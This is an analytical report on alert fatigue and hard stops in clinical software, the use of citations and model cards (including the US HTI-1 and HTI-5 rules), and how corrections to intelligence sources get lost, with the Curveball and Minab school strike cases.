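Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings, including important ones, after receiving many that did not matter. One common explanation is that people get more warnings than they have time to sort through. Another is that they get used to a warning and stop noticing it. A hospital would address the first problem by cutting the number of alerts, and the second by continuing to change how they look.

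Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw did not affect acceptance, and six newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time.

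These results favour the first explanation. They are only associations, and clinicians who get many reminders may differ in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Still, removing repeats looks like a better first step than redesigning the box.

Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. The UCLA alert, by contrast, appeared while the clinician was ordering the test it was about.

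Experience can teach clinicians to dismiss alerts without reading them. Suppose a clinician receives 100 alerts in random order, and 5 of them matter. There is a 58% chance that none of the first ten matters. If it takes 10 seconds to read an alert properly and one second to dismiss it, reading all 100 takes nearly 17 minutes, or more than 3 minutes for each alert that matters.

Suppose a clinician sees 100 warnings and dismisses them all. This is right 95 times, and the five mistakes are hard to see because the harm may appear days later on another ward, or never. If the clinician has a one in ten chance of hearing about harm from each mistake, there is a 59% chance of hearing about none. Most clinicians who dismiss every warning will therefore find that it is quick and seems safe. That conclusion is reasonable given what they have seen, so telling them to be more careful is unlikely to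 help for long.

If the hospital removes 80 of the irrelevant alerts, 5 of the remaining 20 matter, and the chance that none of the first ten matters is less than 2%. The hospital may gain even if it removes one important alert by mistake. Suppose clinicians properly read 20% of the alerts before the change and 60% afterwards. On average, they would catch one of the five important alerts before the change and 2.4 of the remaining four after it. These reading rates are invented, and the gain disappears if the rate rises only to 25%.

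Age warnings are open to the same problem if, say, a box appears for every result more than a day old.

### Which overrides are mistakes

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of studies from 2000 to 2019, reports override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Because that share varies so widely, an override rate alone is weak evidence of whether clinicians are being careless.

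Override rates in newer papers also vary. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, cites rates that can exceed 90% for drug alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about painkillers that the patient's body breaks down slowly for genetic reasons.

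The average override rate in the painkiller study combines two very different groups of patients. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and, by subtraction, only 4% of the alerts for everyone else. Presumably they took the earlier use as a sign that the patient could tolerate the drug. Whether or not they were right, this suggests that they were reading the alerts. The override rate also stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no clear sign of growing fatigue.

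Some overrides are what a designer would want. Clinicians overriding the blood pressure alert could give as their reason that they would repeat the measurement. Those who did so were declining to act on a reading that might no longer hold, but the override rate counts this as a failure. An allergy alert can itself rest on stale data if the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor who overrides a drug alert may still order a follow-up heart tracing because of the alert.

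Someone has to read the patients' records to separate justified overrides from mistakes. When Bates and colleagues did so, 41% of the 137 overrides appeared justified, so at least 56 of the 437 reminders (13%) had flagged a test that the patient probably needed. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overridden alerts about drug combinations and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, even though all of them came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. But more than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of low blood pressure or a sharp fall in it.

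Alerts may work well for repeat tests because they are usually right. *A Machine Learning-Based Guide for Repeated Laboratory Testing in Pediatric Emergency Departments* classified only 7% to 14% of repeat tests as appropriate when a child had recently had the same test outside the hospital. An alert on every such order would be right about nine times in ten, so clinicians would have good reason to keep reading the alerts.

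### When a block delays treatment

If doctors dismiss alerts, a hospital may consider blocking the order instead. The main evidence against blocking orders comes from a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, which Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the trial went.

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one, the software blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. Clinicians could get past the block by telephoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, pharmacists followed the hospital's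 existing practice of telephoning the clinician about the risk.

The block changed what clinicians ordered. After 57% of the blocks, they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of equivalent orders in the control group. The effect weakened after the first three months but lasted to the end of the study.

The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to deny the block to the control group. It later ended the trial early because of what happened to four patients in the group that had the block. One received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who should have received it preventively did not. Two others received their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But only 52 patients in that group had triggered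 a block, so about one in 13 of them went without a drug they needed for a time.

Strom and Schinnar do not conclude that the block did more harm than good. That conclusion would also have required counting the cases of bleeding the block prevented.

The pharmacy was only a telephone call away, so delays of up to three days need explaining. The alert's wording may be partly responsible. Its only solution for a clinician ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic, and it had no instruction for a patient who needed both drugs. A blocked order may also have left nothing on the patient's list to remind the next shift that somebody had wanted the drug. These explanations are guesses, but a designer can guard against both problems.

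One reply is to block only orders that are almost never right. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom said that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously", and gave the example of blocking an order for isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. The Cleveland list of tests that nobody needs twice in a day applies the same principle to a less serious error.

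Another is to make exceptions quick. The Philadelphia block had one exception that clinicians could enter on the spot, and they used it for just seven alerts. A longer list of accepted reasons would have let more patients through without a call. It would also have made the block easier to evade, since a hurried clinician can pick any reason the system accepts.

A block also needs a named person who can release it. The doctor should see who that is, how to reach them and who covers at night, and the blocked order should stay visible until someone has dealt with it. The person who receives the block must also have the authority to challenge it, which is why Procop did not want it to go to a clerk.

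*Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* reports that Cleveland doctors overrode only 3% of the blocks by telephone. This does not prove that the blocks were right, because some doctors may have given up on a test they needed rather than make the call. The paper also notes that the clinic's savings figure left out the time doctors spent calling. According to TechTarget, a review of hard stops found no study that had compared their adverse effects with those of dismissible alerts, so all these replies are sensible precautions with little direct evidence behind them.

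### Which findings apply to other work

Blocking repeat tests works as well as it does partly because going without the repeat is usually safe. If the software refuses a second HbA1c, the patient still has the first result. In Philadelphia, however, a blocked order left a patient without an antibiotic. Blocking a controller who has two aircraft on converging paths may lead to a collision, because the aircraft keep moving while somebody telephones for permission. The first question before copying a hard stop is therefore what happens to the patient or the aircraft while the block is in place.

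The Cleveland figures allow a rough estimate of when a hard stop is worth using instead of a dismissible alert. Suppose 97 of 100 blocked tests are redundant, each costs $16, and the alert would have let half of the redundant ones through. The hard stop then saves about $780 more than the alert, so it is worthwhile only if the three wrong blocks cost less than about $260 each, even before counting anyone's time on the telephone. A late cholesterol result probably costs less than that, but three days without a needed antibiotic could cost far more. If the error that a block prevents is also grave, as with isotretinoin in pregnancy, blocking can be worthwhile even when a wrong block does serious harm.

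Interruptions also do more harm when time is short. A doctor who reads a warning box about a blood test loses only about five seconds, but an airliner at 480 knots covers two thirds of a nautical mile in that time, and the box may hide part of the controller's radar picture. A clinical order, like an approval request from an AI agent, gives the software a natural moment to interrupt before anything has happened. A controller watching traffic makes decisions continuously, so a mark on the aircraft's symbol is usually better than a box.

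Alert fatigue is the finding most likely to hold outside medicine. Ancker and colleagues note that earlier research on other kinds of work had shown that false alarms make people respond less and can harm the task they interrupt. The example of 100 alerts applies wherever warnings are frequent, few of them matter, and mistakes seldom have consequences for the person who made them. The need to cover every route around the screen should also hold, whether that route is a paper form or a radio call.

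The effects may be smaller in other settings. The fall from 65% to 10% at UCLA came from an alert that clinicians rarely saw, about a test that seldom needs repeating so soon, and the alert removed the order by default. Of the 249 clinicians, 201 treated only one patient in the trial, so hardly anyone had time to grow tired of the alert. An operator who saw a similar alert forty times a shift would probably respond to it much less.

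## Whether people check citations, source links and model cards

A doctor can read "Last HbA1c 6.4%, 9 days ago" at a glance because the result and its date fit on one line. Most information about where advice comes from is much longer, so designers usually put it behind a link.

Suppose a hospital screen reads "High risk of sepsis. Lactate 4.1 at 06:10. Start antibiotics within the hour." Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a high level of lactate in the blood can be a sign of it. A doctor who wants to know where these lines came from could look for three different things:

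- the source of a single claim, here the laboratory report on the 06:10 blood sample
- the evidence behind the recommendation, such as the trials and guidelines that favour early antibiotics
- the data from which the risk model learned, for example the records of adult patients at four hospitals from 2014 to 2018

Opening the laboratory report takes one click and can change the decision within seconds, because the doctor can disregard the result if the sample came from another patient. A trial report takes perhaps half an hour to read and applies in the same way to every similar patient, so it makes more sense to read it before the shift. Information about the training data is even less useful at the bedside, because the doctor cannot retrain the model, and knowing that it was trained on data from four hospitals does not show whether this patient's score is right.

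The exception is a limit on which patients the model is for. A doctor treating a 12-year-old needs to know right away if nobody has tested the model on children. But one sentence is enough, and the software can check the patient's age and show "Not tested on patients under 18" only when it applies.

The age of the training data is also separate from the age of the patient's data. A model trained on records from 2014 can use a lactate result from this morning, and a new model can be using one from yesterday.

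### Research citations in clinical trials

Reviews of clinical trials give little sign that citing research to doctors determines whether a decision support system works. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 studies to find out what successful systems had in common. The systems improved practice in 68% of the trials. Four features independently predicted success, and citing research evidence was not one of them: the advice appeared automatically during normal work, it arrived when and where the clinician was deciding, it recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient, and a computer produced it. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice.

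In *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) analysed 162 randomised trials and produced a different list of factors linked to success, which also does not include research citations. Systems were more likely to succeed if they advised patients as well as clinicians, if they required a reason for overriding the advice, or if their own developers ran the evaluation.

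Neither review rules out a benefit from citations. The systems differed in many ways, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. A better test would give doctors the same recommendation and randomly vary whether it includes a citation. Trials like those reviewed also usually count it as a success when clinicians follow the advice. A citation that led a doctor to reject a bad recommendation would therefore count as a failure, even though this is the effect a designer would most want.

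### The US rule on model cards

The United States has tried a nationwide requirement for information about training data. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but certified software supports the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

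HTI-1, a rule published in January 2024 (ONC, 2024), revised the certification requirements for decision aids. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it was trained on and how well it performed. A page with this kind of information is called a model card.

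The rule let developers display the information directly, put it one level below the main screen or link to it, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary from a health technology association. The source attributes also included a citation for the advice and the dates of its release and any revision, so a doctor could find out whether a reminder came from an outdated guideline.

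Less than a year after the cards appeared, ONC proposed to drop all the source attributes in another rule, HTI-5. It also proposed to drop the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. In the proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025, ONC gave several reasons:

- Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information.
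- ONC had found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had "accessed, recorded, or modified a single source attribute".
- It had found no public evidence of better patient care either. It had once estimated that more accurate sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years, and now believed that the expected benefits were not materialising.
- The requirements applied to makers of certified record software but not to other companies selling similar AI tools.
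- Developers said that the requirements were a burden and held back innovation, and a new presidential order called for removing barriers to AI.

ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October, and the requirement for model cards ends on 28 December 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It still dropped the model card requirement, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

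A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the final rule. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but replied that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision aids inside patient records fall outside the FDA's review.

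### What the regulator knew about use

ONC's evidence that clinicians ignored the model cards is weaker than it sounds. Its source for clinicians' lack of time is a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to produce the cards. Those companies may well know how their customers behave, but they also wanted the requirement removed. The association later said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026).

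ONC reported no log of how often people opened the cards, so the number could be zero or many thousands. Finding no public evidence of use doesn't show that it was zero.

Developers can keep such logs. Elsewhere in the same Federal Register document, ONC does cite usage figures from three large developers, for a feature that adds information from other hospitals to a patient's record. Clinicians using Oracle Health's software, for instance, added about 491,000 outside medications a month and rejected 2.69 million. A similar count of opened model cards would have shown whether clinicians were looking at them.

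Even that count would not have shown whether the cards were useful. ONC's forecast of savings depended on hospitals choosing more accurate sepsis tools, which a hospital may do only once every few years. Bedside clicks do not measure those choices, and a few months of experience would probably not reveal them either.

The American Medical Informatics Association, a professional body for people who work with health data, made a similar point in its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026). It called the removal premature and asked what literature review or evaluation had led ONC to its conclusion. It added that developers had already done the work to meet the requirement, so most of the remaining cost was maintenance.

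The opponents' evidence has a different weakness because it comes from surveys of what people say they want. AMIA cites one in which 78% of physicians said information about how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72% said the same of data on its accuracy. In a letter opposing the change, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a survey of members of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. People may not use what they say they want. On the NASA flights with a weather display, passengers rated the age of the radar image as highly visible, yet half did not recall using it.

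### Clicks on sources in AI answers

Better counts exist for the general public. Google puts an AI-written summary with links to its sources above the results of some searches. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

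The summaries may not explain the whole gap between 8% and 15%, because Google shows them for some kinds of search more than others. The 1% does not depend on that comparison, but it is an imperfect measure of checking. Some people who clicked may have wanted to read more rather than check, and some who did not may have recognised the name of a site they trusted. A doctor about to prescribe a drug probably checks more often than someone looking up the length of a film.

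It can be reasonable not to open a source. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and always exposes a wrong answer. If one answer in 50 is wrong, a reader who checks everything spends 25 minutes for each error found. If a better model is wrong once in 500 answers, that time rises to more than four hours. People will therefore have less reason to check as AI systems improve, although each remaining error may do as much harm as before.

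The rule for deciding when to refresh old data also applies to checking sources, so it generally makes sense to check a drug dose but not the length of a film. But readers have to estimate the probability of an error themselves, and seeing several citations may lower their estimate before they open any.

### Trust in citations nobody has opened

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants saw answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. They reported less trust when they checked the citations.

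The result for checking has at least two explanations. Opening a source may have shown participants that it did not support the answer, or participants who already had doubts may have been more likely to open it. Participants chose whether to check, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The effect of the random citations is more informative, because an irrelevant source is no reason to believe an answer. Participants seem to have taken the presence of a source as a sign of quality, and operators could make the same mistake with an exact date on an old map.

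Doctors may react to model cards in the same way. AMIA reports that its physician members would not trust an AI tool unless they at least had the chance to see how its developers trained it. AMIA says they may not always look, but would be more likely to distrust the advice if the information were missing. AMIA gives this as a reason to keep the cards, but it also means that a card could raise a doctor's trust in a poor tool even if the doctor never reads the card.

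Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They listened to people think aloud while using an AI system to answer factual questions, then ran an experiment with 308 participants. When the system explained its answer, participants relied on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. When it provided sources, they relied less on wrong answers.

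The two findings are compatible, because the researchers measured different things. Ding and colleagues asked how much participants trusted an answer. Kim and colleagues measured reliance and looked at right and wrong answers separately. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Citations | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
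|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70 |
| Random | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| Useful | 76 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 80 |

Both kinds of citation raise the number of answers people accept from 70 to 80, so asking people about trust might not reveal a difference between them. But the random citations lead people to accept one more wrong answer, while the useful ones lead them to accept three fewer.

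The tasks probably mattered as well. A relevant source can quickly settle a factual question, but it may only partly support advice about a patient, which often depends on judgement. Neither experiment reproduced the pressure of a ward or a cockpit, where people have less time to open sources.

A designer can still make a source quicker to check. The sepsis screen could show the patient's name and the sample time from the laboratory report beside the lactate figure, and an AI answer could include the sentence a claim is based on. The reader could then compare the claim with its source in a few seconds without leaving the page. The link to the full document should stay, because the software may pick a misleading sentence. Before showing a citation, software can also check that the cited document exists and contains the quoted words, which is worth doing when few readers will check the source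 themselves.

### Readers away from the screen

Another reply to the low counts is that operators were never the main audience. AMIA told ONC that transparency mainly helps health systems evaluate their tools, and that individual clinicians are not expected to study the information while treating patients. It also said that health systems ask vendors for model cards and review them before adopting AI. That contradicts the suggestion that no administrator uses such information, although AMIA gives no numbers.

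Part of the disagreement is about what the cards were for. Healthcare Finance News reported that when HTI-1 came out, the government said the rule would let clinical users assess algorithms for fairness, validity and safety. If that was the goal, clinicians' neglect of the cards is strong evidence that the cards failed, but it is only weak evidence if they were meant to help hospitals choose better tools.

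One careful reader can be enough to catch a problem in a document that many people depend on. If each reader has a 1% chance of opening a source, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 readers opens it, and with 1,000 readers it is almost certain. A model card describes the same tool for every patient in the hospital, so a single committee member who reads it can protect them all if the committee has the power to reject the tool. Often only one person reads a chatbot's answer, so nobody else can check it.

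Some faults are also visible only when someone examines the tool as a whole. The California Department of Justice describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used patients' health care costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A doctor looking at one patient's score could hardly have noticed the problem. A purchaser who read that the tool predicted cost might have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

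California's attorney general began asking hospitals about AI decision aids in 2022. Many replied that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built the models, because vendors treated the details as trade secrets. The state argues that without model cards, hospitals will find it harder to obey the federal rule against discrimination, which requires reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs. If some clinicians find the cards hard to use, the California Department of Justice would rather improve them than abolish them.

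A model card is only as reliable as the company that writes it. California's letter cites a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health AI developer over false claims about its products. A hospital therefore still needs to test a tool on its own patients. It can use the card to decide what to test, such as whether a model trained on adults works for teenagers.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information once the federal requirement ends. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. This may be easy for a large hospital group but harder for a small clinic with little bargaining power. AMIA warns that developers could start charging for features that certification used to guarantee.

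Later investigators need a record of what the tool did in each case, which a model card does not contain. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of a Medicare trial in six states, in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the trial through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians who reviewed the requests raised the figure to 84%, which means they reversed about 22 of every 38 cases that the AI had not approved.

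Nobody could have learned this from even a complete description of the model, and the same holds for a missed case of sepsis. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need to know which version of the model was running at the time, which lactate result it used and when the sample was taken. The software can store all of these without showing them to the doctor, so a designer who removes an unread detail from the display should still keep it in the record.

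## Keeping source ratings and corrections attached to intelligence records

An intelligence assessment may rest on dozens of reports, and people may use it for years after it is written. If one of those reports turns out to be wrong, the assessment's text, endnote dates and source ratings stay the same. A correction helps only if it reaches the people who still rely on the old version, and in several serious failures, corrections never reached them.

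### What US analysts must say about their sources

Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, govern how analysts describe their sources. Under Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources. They can mention factors such as "age and continued currency of information", the source's access and motives, and possible deception. They should also separate reported facts from their own assumptions and point out where a major judgment differs from one in earlier published analysis.

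Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source. The endnote gives the source's originator, an identifier for finding the document, and the date of issue. Analysts also add a short description of the source if its quality matters to the judgment, or if the information is much older than the document that contains it.

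If a 2026 assessment cites a 2024 report about a 2015 visit to a building, the endnote gives 2024, which is a processing time. The reader learns the observation time, 2015, only if the analyst notices the gap and writes it down. The directive does guard against one common way of losing the date by telling analysts to cite the most original usable source instead of a later document that repeats it.

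The requirements apply only to types of product that the agencies have designated. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency can send out an assessment without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources up to 30 days later, so the people who must act fastest may have the least information about where a claim came from. An agency may also remove source details when it prepares a less classified version for a wider audience.

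According to Federal News Network, a December 2024 ODNI standard extended the citation rules to public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

Both directives deal mainly with what an analyst writes at the time of publication. Directive 203 requires that a new assessment explain a change of judgment, but neither directive requires an agency to find the readers of the old assessment and tell them that a source has failed.

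### Two grades for every report

Many military and police forces grade incoming reports with the Admiralty code, which grew out of British naval intelligence around the time of the Second World War. The code grades the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
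| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A dependable informant who passes on an odd rumour might get B4, where the letter rates the source and the number rates the claim. A known liar whose claim several other people confirm might get E1. Rating the source and the claim separately is useful because a source's reliability doesn't always predict whether a particular claim is true.

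Neither scale measures age. A 2013 report that a building belongs to the navy may deserve B2, and it will still carry B2 in 2026 even if the navy has moved out. The number can also go out of date because "confirmed by other sources" depends on what those sources had reported when somebody assigned the grade. The code has no place to record the date of the grade.

The wording of the grades is also vague. In *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army officers with intelligence training to express the grades as numbers. The officers disagreed widely about the probability a given grade implied. When a report had both grades, they gave more weight to the credibility of the information than to the reliability of the source.

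Directive 203 addresses a similar problem in forecasts by assigning probability ranges to its terms, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, criticise the Admiralty code for lacking such ranges and for treating reliability as a fixed property of a source. A port worker may be an excellent source on which ships have docked and a poor one on what the admiral intends, but the code gives the worker a single letter for both. Irwin and Mandel would rather have analysts estimate the probability that the information is accurate.

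The grades for source reliability and information credibility often match. An early US Army study of reports from field exercises, by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), found that nearly nine in ten reports had matching grades, such as B2 or C3. Some agreement is expected, because reliable sources tend to supply true information. But such close agreement suggests that many graders chose one grade and based the other on it.

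A reader who treats the two grades as separate pieces of evidence can misjudge a report if the grader copied one grade from the other. Suppose the reader starts at even odds, and each grade by itself would justify odds of four to one that the report is true. Two independent grades would raise the odds to 16 to one, a probability of 94%. If one grade was copied, it adds no evidence, and the probability is 80%.

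Newer experiments tested how analysts judge information when its grades conflict. In *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) showed professional analysts (25 in one experiment and 27 in another) every combination of the six letters and six numbers, and the analysts estimated the probability that each piece of information was accurate. They treated the top three grades on each scale as broadly positive and the next two as negative, with "cannot be judged" in between.

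The analysts agreed less with each other when the two grades were further apart, and they were also less consistent with themselves when the same combination came up again. This is a problem for the code, because the reason for having two scales is to allow combinations such as B4 and E1. However, the analysts saw only the grades, and they might have resolved some of the conflicts if they had also seen the text of the report.

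A designer who shows source ratings should keep a few words of explanation next to them. "Reliable source, but no one has confirmed this since 2013" takes a second longer to read than the rating B3, but a hurried reader can see what the doubt is about.

### Ten analysts and a rocket failure

Even a careful reader can use an outdated statement if the correction is in a different document. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, studied how this happens. They asked ten professional intelligence analysts to explain the causes and consequences of the failure of Ariane 501, the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5. The analysts had a database of about 2,000 documents, little time, and no special knowledge of rockets.

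The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off on 4 June 1996. Its guidance software, which engineers had reused from the smaller Ariane 4, tried to store a number too large for the space available. Both guidance computers shut down, and the main computer then steered on meaningless data. An inquiry board explained this in July, so anyone writing about the failure in the first weeks could only guess at the cause or repeat what officials had said.

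The task resembled a real assignment to brief someone on an unfamiliar subject by a deadline. The analysts searched by keyword, narrowed the results to a manageable number, and chose which documents to open largely by title and date. They then built their accounts around a few documents that seemed especially good.

Patterson and colleagues had identified beforehand a few documents that were particularly useful for answering the question. Several analysts missed most of these, or opened them without relying on them. Narrowing a search until there are few enough results to read can exclude the best document, and the analyst gets no sign that this has happened.

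The errors in the analysts' briefings had three causes. Some analysts filled gaps with assumptions that did not apply to this rocket, some repeated mistakes in the documents, and some used statements that later events had overturned. For example, the next flight was postponed several times before it took place in October 1997, so an article could report the planned launch date accurately when it was published and be wrong a month later.

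These analysts could see the documents' dates, but could not tell from them whether a later article contradicted an earlier one. A date of June 1996 shows only that an article is older than one from September. An analyst who never found the September article had no particular reason to look for it.

Corrections are also easy to miss because there are usually fewer of them. Suppose 30 articles repeat an early claim and one later article corrects it. An analyst who opens ten of the 31 at random will see the claim at least nine times but has only a 32% chance of seeing the correction. The analyst may even mistake the repetition for confirmation and rate the claim 1 under the Admiralty code.

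The analysts who made fewer mistakes spent longer on the task, read more documents and relied on better ones. A sample of ten people is too small to show which of these mattered most, or whether these analysts would have done well anyway. More time would probably have helped, but analysts on a deadline don't have it. A mark on the June article showing that a later one had superseded it would have taken almost no time to read.

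### Curveball and the report that stayed in circulation

In the Ariane study, the correction was somewhere in the analysts' own database. Secrecy and divisions between offices can keep corrections further from analysts, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The *Report to the President* (2005) by the US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction describes what happened.

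"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi defector in Germany who described mobile plants for making biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and shared the results with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated about 100 reports in 2000 and 2001. In October 2002 the US agencies stated in a national intelligence estimate, their formal joint judgment, that Iraq had such plants. The commission found that this conclusion rested almost entirely on Curveball, whose story was false.

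In the autumn of 2002, a German official told a senior CIA officer that the defector might be a fabricator. Some CIA staff who dealt with human sources took the warning seriously, but the agency's weapons analysts defended the reports. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA did not withdraw the reports until May 2004.

CIA officers told the commission that they had passed their doubts up to their superiors, but the agency's leaders said they did not remember hearing them. Better software might not have settled the matter, since the people who knew of the doubts disagreed about them. But anyone who opened one of the 100 reports during those months would have found no sign that the CIA was arguing about its source.

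In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that another Iraqi source, who had also described mobile laboratories, was a fabricator. But the original report stayed in circulation, and the claim appeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech.

An age label would have made things worse here, because the report was less than a year old when Powell spoke and its date would have reassured readers. The report became unusable because of what the DIA learned about its source, whether or not anything in Iraq had changed. The DIA recorded this in a separate document that users did not see or did not connect with the report.

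### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation when O'Connor's article appeared in Newsweek on 26 November 2026. Members of Congress had been demanding them since at least July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, Reuters, 2026). The public account therefore depends on unnamed officials and satellite pictures, and parts of it conflict.

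The school shared a block with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. A Washington Post analysis of satellite pictures, also printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears as early as 2017 on Google Earth, which anyone with an internet connection could have checked.

The US target record had not changed. According to *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a Guardian article carried by Reader Supported News, specialists designate buildings as possible targets years in advance, with several layers of oversight. A former senior defence official told the Guardian that an entry might then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. Just Security, summarising press reports of the preliminary inquiry, attributes the strike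 to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, a technology news outlet. By then, the building that the US listed as a naval facility had become a school. The analyst's note was in a tool with no link to the target database, and the people choosing targets never saw it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN, describes a surveillance tool that picked up the changes but whose findings never reached the database. The two reports may describe the same lapse.

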